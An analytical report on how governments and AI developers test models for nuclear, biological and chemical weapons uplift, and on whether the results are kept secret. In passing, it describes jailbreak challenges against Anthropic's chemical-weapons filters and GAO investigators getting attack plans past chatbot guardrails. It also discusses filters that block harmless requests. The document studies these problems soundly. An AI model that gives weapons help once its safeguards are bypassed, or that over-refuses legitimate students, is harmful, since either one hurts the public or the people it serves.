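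Adoption may also be harder than Anthropic's spokesperson suggested. A developer can copy the method of writing synthetic prompts, but it needs NNSA's approval to receive the controlled list. It would then have to test the filter on its own users' questions, which may differ from those put to Claude, and pay people to review the flags. OpenAI had less reason to take on that work after it stopped tracking nuclear risk as a category and concentrated its safeguards on biological and chemical threats.

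Other developers could not use the method. NNSA would presumably not give its indicators to a Chinese company, and developers of open-weight models can't make the people who download them run a filter. Someone Claude's classifier might catch can switch to such a model, so the filter reduces the danger from Claude more than the danger from AI as a whole.

The Forum also identified a gap that wider adoption would not close. Its experts on theft and sabotage struggled to identify nuclear knowledge that is harmful on its own. A question about a site's delivery schedule or staff could come from a supplier, a local reporter or a thief, and it might contain no nuclear vocabulary. Indicators meant to recognise weapons development would probably miss it. The Forum's other suggestions include limiting the sensitive information that nuclear operators make public and removing certain information from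 models, although it calls the effectiveness of filtering training data an open research question.

### The classifier in 2026

It is unclear whether the classifier is still running. Anthropic has not announced expanding it beyond the original share of traffic, replacing it or switching it off. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, has additional safeguards in high-risk fields "such as biology and cybersecurity", according to Anthropic's system card. The card has chapters on both subjects but none on nuclear risk.

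Despite that omission, Anthropic could have kept the monitor in place through several releases. A system card mainly describes one model, whereas a monitor of the type the company announced in 2025 runs alongside whichever models the public is using.

A developer chooses how cautious a filter should be. In the same card, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers, which it set with a wide safety margin, would continue to block some harmless requests. In the nuclear test, the classifier raised no false alarms and missed about one harmful prompt in twenty. A lower threshold would probably have caught some of the missed prompts, but it would also have flagged more harmless prompts from students and people following the news.

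The classifier can run without NNSA, so it could have survived the government's break with Anthropic in February 2026, when, as Salem reported, the Energy Department began reviewing its dealings with the company. But NNSA based the indicators on red teaming of models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models can help with longer and harder technical tasks, which may call for different warning signs. If the review cut off NNSA's advice, Anthropic could still improve the software and reduce its false alarms, but it would have no authoritative source for new indicators.

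## Biological and chemical tests

The US government also planned classified tests of whether AI models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, but its instructions for these were far looser than for nuclear tests. Most of the public evidence in these fields comes from unclassified work, including scores on sets of questions and trials in which volunteers with little or no laboratory experience tried to do real experiments with an AI model's help.

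### A roadmap and a pilot project

Under section 3.3(g) of Memorandum 25, the government would "advance classified evaluations" of how far AI models could create or worsen deliberate chemical and biological threats. Biden did not say who would run them. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute had 210 days, until 22 May 2025, to write a roadmap in consultation with the Pentagon and other agencies. They had to consider how many tests to run and in what order, how to protect secret information, and how to maintain the methods over time. The roadmap would go to the President's national security adviser.

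Homeland Security also had a continuing role as adviser. It would supply threat information, judge whether proposed tests were feasible, help other agencies interpret the results and suggest ways to reduce the risks. The Energy Department had 270 days, until 21 July 2025, to set up a pilot project with the experts and facilities for classified tests.

NNSA had a deadline for its first nuclear evaluation, but no agency had one for classified testing of a model for biological or chemical risk. It was also unclear which agency was in charge. *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government’s Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024) described Homeland Security as responsible for chemical and biological threats, but Biden gave that department only an advisory role and a share in writing the roadmap.

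Biden did not require anyone to publish the roadmap or announce the pilot, so the agencies could have completed both without the public knowing. The closest public documents don't show whether they did. Los Alamos scientists published a biology study in December 2025, but it is not evidence that the pilot existed, because the laboratory paid for it from its own research fund and had announced it before Biden signed the memorandum. CAISI and other agencies spent a week red teaming Claude Opus 4.6 on biology in early 2026, but they could have done this without a classified system.

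In June 2026 the White House cancelled Memorandum 25 and its "associated guidance", which may have included the roadmap if the agencies had finished it.

### How a test could resemble a weapons programme

Biden directed that the roadmap consider safeguards to keep the tests from being mistaken for "offensive capability development". Such a mistake would matter because the United States belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also promise not to develop weapons or equipment for delivering such agents.

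The Biological Weapons Convention judges work largely by its purpose and the quantities involved, rather than by a list of forbidden experiments. The same bacteria can therefore be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a weapons plant. A government scientist who asks a chatbot how to make a pathogen is probably acting lawfully, because the scientist produces no agent and has a protective purpose, to find out what a member of the public could learn.

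Tests become harder to justify as they become more realistic. Checking whether a model's instructions work means following them in a laboratory, and if the instructions are for a real weapon agent, a government laboratory would be making that agent. Fine-tuning raises a similar problem, because testers who trained a model on secret biological data to see how dangerous it could become would have built a tool useful to a weapons programme.

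The United States has had a similar dispute before. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the Pentagon had built a small germ production plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment, to find out whether terrorists could do the same without attracting attention. The plant made only harmless microbes. In a separate project, the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and officials disagreed about whether the Biological Weapons Convention allowed that. The Nevada project had much the same purpose as an uplift study, but anyone who discovered it without an explanation could reasonably have taken it for the start of a weapons programme.

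Secrecy makes such a misunderstanding more likely. The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme after joining it, so governments have reason to doubt one another's assurances. Classifying a test keeps dangerous answers from the public but also prevents other governments from seeing that its purpose is defensive. A roadmap that only the President's advisers could read would not have reassured them, even if its safeguards were excellent.

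Some safeguards could work even if the test questions stay secret. Testers could use harmless stand-ins for dangerous agents, rule out laboratory work on the real ones, and have lawyers outside the programme review each design. The United States could also describe the tests in general terms in the yearly declarations on biological defence research that the convention's members have agreed to exchange.

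The legal position is clearer for chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows protective research, but it limits how much of the most dangerous chemicals a country may make, and an international inspectorate checks compliance. A government testing a model's chemistry in a laboratory would be subject to those limits and to inspection.

### Scores on biology questions

The first official results came from joint pre-deployment tests by the American and British institutes in late 2024. US AISI, as CAISI was then known, took its biology questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark (a standard test) of everyday research tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received 1,166 multiple-choice questions from five of the benchmark's eight categories (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Biologists with doctorates had already answered questions from LAB-Bench, which allowed a comparison with the model.

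The model did clearly worse than the experts at planning DNA assembly, correcting laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures. It matched them at reading tables. It did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but only when US AISI let it write and run code.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) used the same five categories for their December report on OpenAI's o1 model. o1 appeared weaker than the experts on four of them and about equal on tables. US AISI then asked it each DNA assembly question 20 times and scored its most frequent answer, which raised its score to the experts' level. A tester with little time could therefore underrate what a model can do for a patient user.

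US AISI also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the models had to produce an answer instead of picking one from a list. Scores generally fell, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had inflated them. But the marking was harsh, and many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 where the answer key had 379.

US AISI considered DNA assembly one of the three categories most relevant to biological risk, but the category has only 33 questions. If a model answers half correctly, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way, so the test could easily miss a real improvement from one model to the next.

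Neither report contains a public finding about weapons. US AISI wrote that it had tested Claude's help with ordinary research, not its knowledge of biological weapons, and that it was uncertain what o1's abilities meant for real-world risk. UK AISI ran its own biology tests on both models but withheld the findings. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the government's cyber defence agency read transcripts of o1's attempts at the hacking tests, but the biology chapter mentions no similar review by outside agencies.

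LAB-Bench was also a fairly weak test of how dangerous a model is. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* rated a practical virology test as substantially more informative, partly because its questions target know-how that laboratory workers usually learn by experience.

UK AISI became more open in December 2025, when its *Frontier AI Trends Report* reported that models had first matched its experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and by then exceeded them by up to 60%. The experts had scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. If the 60% is relative, a model that far ahead in biology would have scored about 61%.

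The experts' low scores are not very surprising, since the questions were specialised and biologists know little outside their own field. UK AISI also counted people with at least four years in biosecurity policy as experts, and some of them may never have worked in a laboratory. A model can outscore this group and still be less useful than a good virologist on the virologist's own subject.

Models have also become better at giving practical advice. UK AISI found them up to 90% better than human experts at helping someone troubleshoot an experiment. In late 2024 it saw the first models that could write experimental protocols its assessors judged accurate, and it later confirmed that such protocols were feasible in a laboratory.

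In 2026 UK AISI also examined models that work with proteins instead of text. It found that leaving dangerous material out of their training data worked and did little damage to their other abilities. But someone who downloaded such a model might be able to restore the missing abilities by fine-tuning it.

A benchmark stops distinguishing between strong models as their scores approach the maximum. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee et al., 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that many tasks in common biology benchmarks no longer provided useful information. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think matter most for real risks. Similarly, when the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested an unreleased model with its biological content filters switched off, the model outscored every human expert on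 the knowledge questions. Results on the longer, computer-based tasks were less conclusive.

### DualChem

Chemistry had no comparable government-backed test until 28 October 2026, when Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI developers and governments, released DualChem. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it was the first benchmark from a research agreement that Scale and CAISI had announced in February 2025. By the time DualChem was released, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Scale had asked officials which national security subject to start with, and they chose chemistry.

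Experts compiled DualChem's 600 questions about designing molecules, making them and handling chemical information, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed the questions. Earlier benchmarks had concentrated on openly harmful requests, but DualChem's questions are ambiguous, since the same procedure could make a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered half the questions correctly. The best reached about 67%. With 600 questions the margin of error is about 4 points either way, so chance alone can't explain the gap between the typical and best scores.

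Scale also found that the models often disagreed with the experts about how serious a question's risk was. In most cases, the models answered even when they had recognised that a question could have harmful uses. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

It's hard to say how many of these questions a model should refuse. Most people who ask an ambiguous chemistry question are students or working chemists, and a model that refused them all would be like a nuclear filter that flagged every conversation about reactors. The lack of a link between risk and refusal is more concerning than the number of refusals, because it means the refusals were poorly targeted.

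Sehwag said the team wanted to learn how much uplift a novice could get from a model. A question set can't measure that directly because no novice takes part. As with OpenAI's nuclear questions, the scores are also hard to interpret without human experts' scores to compare them with.

### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

Measuring uplift requires laboratory tests with people. In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that they would study how GPT-4o, a model that could process speech and images, might help people with physical laboratory work. At that stage, Los Alamos planned to observe experts performing harmless standard tasks.

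The scientists had changed both the participants and the model by the time they published *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). They recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never done such work. They dropped speech and video after volunteers found them distracting and the model invented equipment features, repeatedly telling people to press a red button that didn't exist. Five participants used OpenAI's o1 model through ChatGPT along with the internet, and five used only the internet.

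The task, a common one, was to insert a gene into harmless bacteria so that they produced a precursor of insulin. It took three days, and anyone who failed could try a second time. An expert briefly helped people who got stuck.

| Outcome | ChatGPT and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
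| Laboratory analysis confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Romero-Severson and colleagues reported the first two results in their text. The third comes from their table of individual results and matters because they had defined success as detecting the product. By that measure, one more person succeeded in the AI group than in the other group. Even the larger gap on the first attempt is weak evidence, because if ChatGPT had made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still have occurred by chance about a quarter of the time.

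The scientists described the study as a pilot and their results as "consistent with skills-based uplift occurring". Los Alamos National Laboratory was less careful on its website, where it said the findings showed ways that AI can uplift novices. The paper is more useful for what it shows about running such tests. The task was too easy to detect much uplift, since most of the control group eventually finished it without the model.

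Romero-Severson and colleagues went further, arguing that uplift studies should not aim for statistical significance at all because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. They think scientists learn more by watching closely where a model helps or misleads someone. Close observation did produce the red-button finding, which suggests that having models refuse to give detailed instructions for operating certain laboratory equipment is a possible safeguard. But a government deciding whether to restrict a model also needs to know how large the effect is, which it can't learn from descriptions of ten people.

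### The trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, came closer to an answer with a randomised controlled trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The developers' safety classifiers were off, though the models may still have been trained to refuse some requests.

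Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked on five tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a virus that laboratories routinely handle as a safe research tool. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

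Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, the share of people who completed the three central tasks, before the trial began. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them, a difference well within chance.

Before concluding that AI didn't help, one has to consider how little nine successes can reveal. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Outside experts and skilled forecasters had guessed 12% and 27%. The tasks turned out to be much harder, so the trial had too few successes to detect anything but a very large effect. With the same type of statistical test, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 5% to 10% would require roughly

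n = 6.18 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 340

people in each group, more than four times as many as took part.

The intermediate results favoured the AI group slightly. Of its members, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the main result.

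Participants found the models less helpful than they had hoped, and the AI group's opinion of them fell between the second week and the eighth. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not recognize the mistakes. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, which suggests that more access would not have helped them.

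The trial is strong evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. It is weaker evidence about the danger today, because models have improved, people have had more practice with them, and a determined attacker would have longer than eight weeks. But the trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which an attacker would have to do, so real success rates could be lower than in the trial.

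### Better on paper than at the bench

Trials limited to written or computer work have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices using several AI models beat a control group on seven of eight computer-based benchmarks. They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. On many tasks, though, the models did better alone than when novices used them.

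UK AISI also found a large effect. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute checked the ability in a real laboratory, and its internal studies also found that novices with access to AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. However, the ratio alone gives little information about the danger, because a fivefold increase could mean a rise from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%.

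These results don't contradict the trial with 153 novices, because a good written plan is only part of an experiment. The participants in the Nth Country Experiment also stopped at a plan, and for nuclear weapons the remaining obstacle was obtaining fissile material. In biology the obstacle is largely manual skill and judgment, which people normally acquire by practising beside someone experienced. A model could weaken that obstacle as it gets better at using a photograph or video to explain what went wrong. In the 2025 trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

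### What secrecy could add

As in nuclear testing, threat intelligence could improve the choice of questions. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed, then killed people with nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Investigators and scholars have written extensively about its scientists' mistakes, and a test could check whether a model would have corrected them. For more recent plots, only people with clearances may have that kind of detail.

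Governments also have unpublished data on dangerous agents from defensive research and, in some cases, past weapons programmes. These data would give cleared graders the same kind of advantage they have in nuclear tests, though probably a smaller one because much more of biology is public.

The most practical benefit of classified testing may be that it keeps the questions secret. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, learning the test rather than the subject. Scale has therefore kept DualChem's questions private. This protects them less than a classified network would, because anyone who tests a commercial model over the internet has to send the questions to its developer. Secrecy will become more valuable as older benchmarks become less useful, since a good new question is expensive to write and may lose its value once a model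 has trained on it.

Secrecy would help much less in testing whether a beginner can turn a model's advice into a working experiment. Participants in a classified trial would need clearances, which would limit recruitment to a small group of government employees and contractors. Los Alamos recruited from its own workforce even for an unclassified study, and enrolled ten people. A classified trial would also have to use harmless substitutes for dangerous pathogens, because no responsible laboratory would let beginners handle the real ones. Harmless tasks usually don't need to be secret.

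### What open trials do better

Because Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, they could not quietly replace it with a more striking result from the people who attended nearly every session. Among those people, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of the others, a statistically significant difference. A secret report could lead with such a figure, and few readers would be able to ask what the planned main measure was.

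Open publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. In the Los Alamos paper, the text describes one additional control participant succeeding on the second attempt, while the table shows two. The slip is minor, and the paper's total of three out of five is correct, but any reader can find it and can count how many people produced the protein. Outsiders can also repeat the experiment with a newer model, a harder task or more people. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) makes a similar case for publishing evaluation details. Developers already share many of these details with government institutes, but the methods are immature and testers sometimes work in a hurry, so a wider group of reviewers would help.

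Open trials are slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. Romero-Severson and colleagues doubted that anyone could run such a trial for every release. They proposed a few large trials, perhaps run by a group of institutions, to find exactly where models help people. Researchers could then build quick tests of those points for each new model.

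Classified knowledge could make such a plan more useful. Officials who know which steps have defeated real plotters could ask outside researchers to study harmless versions of them, mixed in with other steps so that the choice reveals less. DualChem already divides the work a little in this way, in that officials picked the field and Scale's experts compiled the questions. An advisory board that included national security experts assessed the risks of publishing Hong and colleagues' trial and authorised its release.

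## What the public learns about the results

The developer and the public learn less about the results of a classified test than the people who run it. The NNSA specialists who question a model read its full answers and know which ones are correct. The developer gets a summary, and until June 2026 the President was supposed to get one too. The public usually learns only that testing took place, and often not which model was tested.

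### From the testers to the President

NNSA gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, so the company doesn't know exactly what alarmed or reassured the testers. Anthropic later offered other developers the resources behind its nuclear filter, but these probably contain even less of what the testers found.

Biden's Memorandum 25 widened the audience for the results within government. Besides the 30-day rule for sharing results with the AI Safety Institute, it required two annual reports to the President, with the first of each due by 21 July 2025.

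In its report, the Energy Department had to summarise its findings from every nuclear and radiological evaluation of the past 12 months and judge whether its tools and methods were adequate. It also had to recommend any corrective action, including steps to prevent the disclosure of Restricted Data. The AI Safety Institute's report covered its own tests and those that other agencies shared with it. The Institute had to record whether each problem needed a fix and whether the fix worked, and to judge its own methods. The President could therefore receive the same nuclear finding from both the Energy Department's weapons experts and a summary by the Institute, which is part of a standards agency.

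The judgment on methods may have been the most valuable part, because the President could have used it to decide how far to trust a clean result. Neither provision mentions Congress or the public, and neither calls for an unclassified summary.

The first reports were due six months into Trump's second term. No copy of either is public, so outsiders can't tell whether the agencies wrote them. The second reports were due by 21 July 2026. Trump cancelled the memorandum on 5 June, so the agencies were required to produce at most one report of each kind.

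Agencies can still share results with CAISI, for example through its TRAINS Taskforce, but no public rule sets a deadline for doing so. The public text of NSPM-11, the White House's replacement memorandum, requires reports only on other subjects, such as waivers for disfavoured companies and methods for testing the AI that the government uses. Officials may eventually publish those methods.

### What developers publish

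In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic wrote of NNSA's nuclear and radiological evaluations, "We do not publish the results of these evaluations". The company added that the results inform safety measures it develops with the agency. The passage refers to Anthropic's models in general, so a reader can't tell whether NNSA tested Opus 4.5 itself. Nor can a reader tell whether NNSA found anything.

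Anthropic reports on biology very differently in the same card, listing ten kinds of evaluation with scores and thresholds. On a virology test that includes images, for instance, Opus 4.5 scored about 48%, while human experts averaged 22%. Anthropic concluded that the model did not need the company's next level of safeguards, and readers who disagree can use the published numbers to dispute that conclusion.

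CAISI and UK AISI tested Opus 4.5 before its release and were also due to receive a "minimally redacted" copy of Anthropic's report on its capabilities. The two government institutes therefore saw more of Anthropic's evidence than the public did. Anthropic saw only a little of NNSA's evidence.

The table compares what developers and NIST have disclosed about weapons tests of particular models.

| Developer and model | Nuclear | Biological |
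|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Names NNSA, withholds the results | Publishes its own scores, names CAISI and UK AISI as testers |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Describes the NNSA partnership as continuing | Reports a week of red teaming by CAISI and other agencies |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Says unnamed government organisations were among the outside testers | Same statement |
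| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | No chapter on nuclear risk | Gives its overall judgment as a broad band |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | Publishes its own unclassified scores, says a full evaluation needs the Energy Department | Rates the risk medium |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | No rating | Rates the capability "High" |
| Google DeepMind and xAI, all models | NIST announced agreements that support classified testing but lists no assessment of their models | Same |

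An empty nuclear entry may mean that nobody tested the model, or that the developer chose not to mention a test. Anthropic's later entries are also hard to interpret because the company dropped nuclear weapons from its main risk thresholds in 2026.

Outsiders can at least examine the system cards that developers publish. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers assessed how transparent and verifiable the cards were but did not test the models. Publishing the cards also makes mistakes easier to correct. Two days after releasing the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, Anthropic listed several corrections, including one to its description of a set of results.

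### Forty evaluations and seven reports

The Congressional Research Service noted in July 2026 that the government's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. NIST renegotiated those agreements before May 2026 but has not said whether the new versions provide for it.

NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026. NIST's list of the centre's announcements, which runs to late November, includes six assessments of particular models. Five are of Chinese models made by DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and the sixth is one of two joint reports that the American and British institutes published in late 2024. The other joint report brings the total to seven.

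Only four of the seven are old enough to be among the 40, so CAISI had published at most about one evaluation in ten. The count may leave out Chinese models, because NIST gave it while describing tests under agreements with developers, and none of the five companies that have signed one is Chinese. In that case, CAISI had published two of more than 40 evaluations, both from 2024. NIST's list includes no later assessment of an American model.

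This pattern has a possible innocent explanation and a possible political one. The innocent explanation is that anyone can download the weights of many Chinese models, so CAISI can test them without the developer's consent and owes the developer no confidentiality. The political explanation is that CAISI must track international competition, which gives it a reason to publicise the weaknesses of foreign models. Either way, readers can't use the published reports to judge how risky American models are.

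*The Wall Street Journal* reported on 9 June 2026 that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews while agencies carried out Trump's order on hacking tests. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the story, officials were increasingly worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing internally. In May the Commerce Department had removed, without explanation, a section of its website describing CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

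In a letter on 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, citing CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which had warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese products. He also noted that under Trump's order the NSA director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

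Three weeks later, the American and British institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The pause had therefore either ended or never applied to Chinese models. The assessment covers only hacking.

### Why officials keep results secret

Some results would be dangerous to publish. If NNSA announced that a model had helped its testers past a hard step in weapon design, would-be bomb makers would learn which product to use. If it also published the test questions and which of the model's answers it had marked correct, they could put the same questions to the same model and collect a set of verified answers. The questions are sensitive even without the answers, because they reveal which steps NNSA considers difficult.

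A total score reveals much less. A reader who learns that a model answered 10 of 60 secret questions correctly doesn't know what the questions were or which answers were right. Publishing the total is dangerous mainly when the score is high.

If NNSA published only low scores, people could infer which models had scored high. If it tested ten models and announced that nine were harmless, for example, anyone seeking help with a weapon would know which one to try. NNSA can avoid this problem by refusing to comment on any result.

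As a compromise, NNSA could publish a random half of its reassuring results. Suppose that 10 of 100 tested models are dangerous. NNSA would announce that 45 models were harmless and say nothing about the other 45 harmless models or the 10 dangerous ones. An attacker who picked one of the 55 unannounced models at random would have an 18% chance of finding a dangerous one, compared with 10% without the announcements. This modest advantage would be smaller in practice, because the attacker would also not know which models NNSA had never tested.

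Another reason to withhold results is that companies volunteer their models for testing, and some would probably stop if the government published unflattering findings about their products. Secrecy protects the companies as well as the testing programme, so officials have to be careful not to present commercial embarrassment as a danger to national security.

### What the silence costs

Nobody without a clearance can repeat NNSA's tests, so only the few people who can read the report could find a mistake in them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith" without verifiable evidence. When the tests are secret, the public has to trust both the company that built the model and the agency that tested it.

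Secrecy also prevents people from comparing companies. The government can publish test results that name the products tested, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, did in November 2026. Dille (2026) reports in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* that the guardrails on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok failed to stop federal investigators from developing detailed plans for attacks. Investigators can report that a guardrail failed without publishing the plan. But the GAO tested whether the products would help, and it is much harder to say publicly how good the help was when the subject is a nuclear weapon.

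Classification can also hide good news, and this loss gets the least attention. NNSA has been testing commercial models since 2024, and it may have found that they add little to what a physics library offers. If so, OpenAI was right to give nuclear risk a lower priority, and Anthropic's filter mostly inconveniences students and journalists. If NNSA found the opposite, OpenAI's decision looks careless. Companies are choosing safeguards and legislators are drafting bills without the evidence that could settle the question.

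The same gap limits research on whether testing works. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* analyses public evidence of how companies responded to outside evaluations. Any changes Anthropic made after a private warning from NNSA would be missing unless the company announced them.

### Ways to publish part of a result

Anthropic already reports its chemical and biological judgments in broad bands. In July 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to making known types of weapon, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to novel ones. Publishing a band reveals no test questions, but it hides gradual change, since a model can improve a great deal without leaving its band. In the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic described this as a "frog-boiling effect", in which small steps mask the crossing of an important threshold.

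NNSA could report nuclear risk in three bands, according to whether a model gave no meaningful help beyond public sources, some help or substantial help. It would have to delay announcing the top band until the developer had fixed or withdrawn the model. That would work for a model on a company's own servers but not for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

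In late November 2026 CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, released draft practices for measuring uplift and invited comments until 22 February 2027 (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Publishing a method lets outsiders criticise a test's design before anyone relies on its results, even if those results stay secret.

In 2025 a group of researchers proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. Under STREAM, developers should explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they built and graded it, and how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities. They should also report the scores of the model and of people who took the same test, and explain how they interpreted the results.

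NNSA could answer many of these questions without revealing anything about weapons. It could publish which model version it tested, whether the safeguards were on, how many hours the red teamers spent, and how long after the public release they finished. It could also report whether the testers found knowledge deliberately planted in a control model. The public still would not know from these facts whether Claude is dangerous, but could judge how much weight a "no concerns" statement deserved.

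The best example of a redacted report is Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025). It explains the protections Anthropic adopted for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons. Anthropic removed proprietary information, preliminary analyses, and information that could help attackers, but kept the reasoning and many of the numbers.

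Anthropic published results from a public challenge in which people tried to get past an earlier version of its filters and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who succeeded with the first question, only four succeeded with all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours and that they averaged 50. It also published the main reason to doubt that these results apply to its public service, where the filters were smaller and designed to raise fewer false alarms, so they might be easier to beat.

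Anthropic still published enough detail for readers to check its claims. The company wrote that answers from an unprotected model scored "consistently much higher" than answers people got by breaking through the filters. Its table supports this for seven of the eight questions. On the second question, the answers obtained by breaking through averaged 4.8 points and the unprotected model's averaged 4.4. This exception hardly affects the conclusion, because the answers obtained by breaking through still scored about 30% lower over all eight questions, but readers could not have found it if Anthropic had published only the conclusion.

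A weakness of redaction is that the company decides what to remove. In early 2026, Anthropic began publishing risk reports, which it expects to issue every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes sections on the scope of its redactions and its coverage of unreleased models. Companies normally publish system cards only when they release a model, so the section on unreleased models gives the public some information about systems it can't use.

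The Energy Department could have redacted its yearly report to the President in the same way. The findings on each model would have stayed secret, but a short unclassified version could probably have included the judgment on whether the department's methods were adequate.

### California, New York and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a capable model trained with less computation may not be covered. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and the results, and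 disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

The Act lets a company remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal law. The federal-law exception covers Restricted Data. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. If NNSA counts as an outside evaluator, a developer might satisfy the Act with one sentence saying that NNSA tested the model and the results are secret. Some of the 2026 system cards contain less than that. The Act also lets developers set their own risk thresholds, so a company can comply while treating nuclear weapons as a minor concern.

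New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach closely, including the requirement to publish safety frameworks. It requires serious safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, but the reports go to state officials, not the public.

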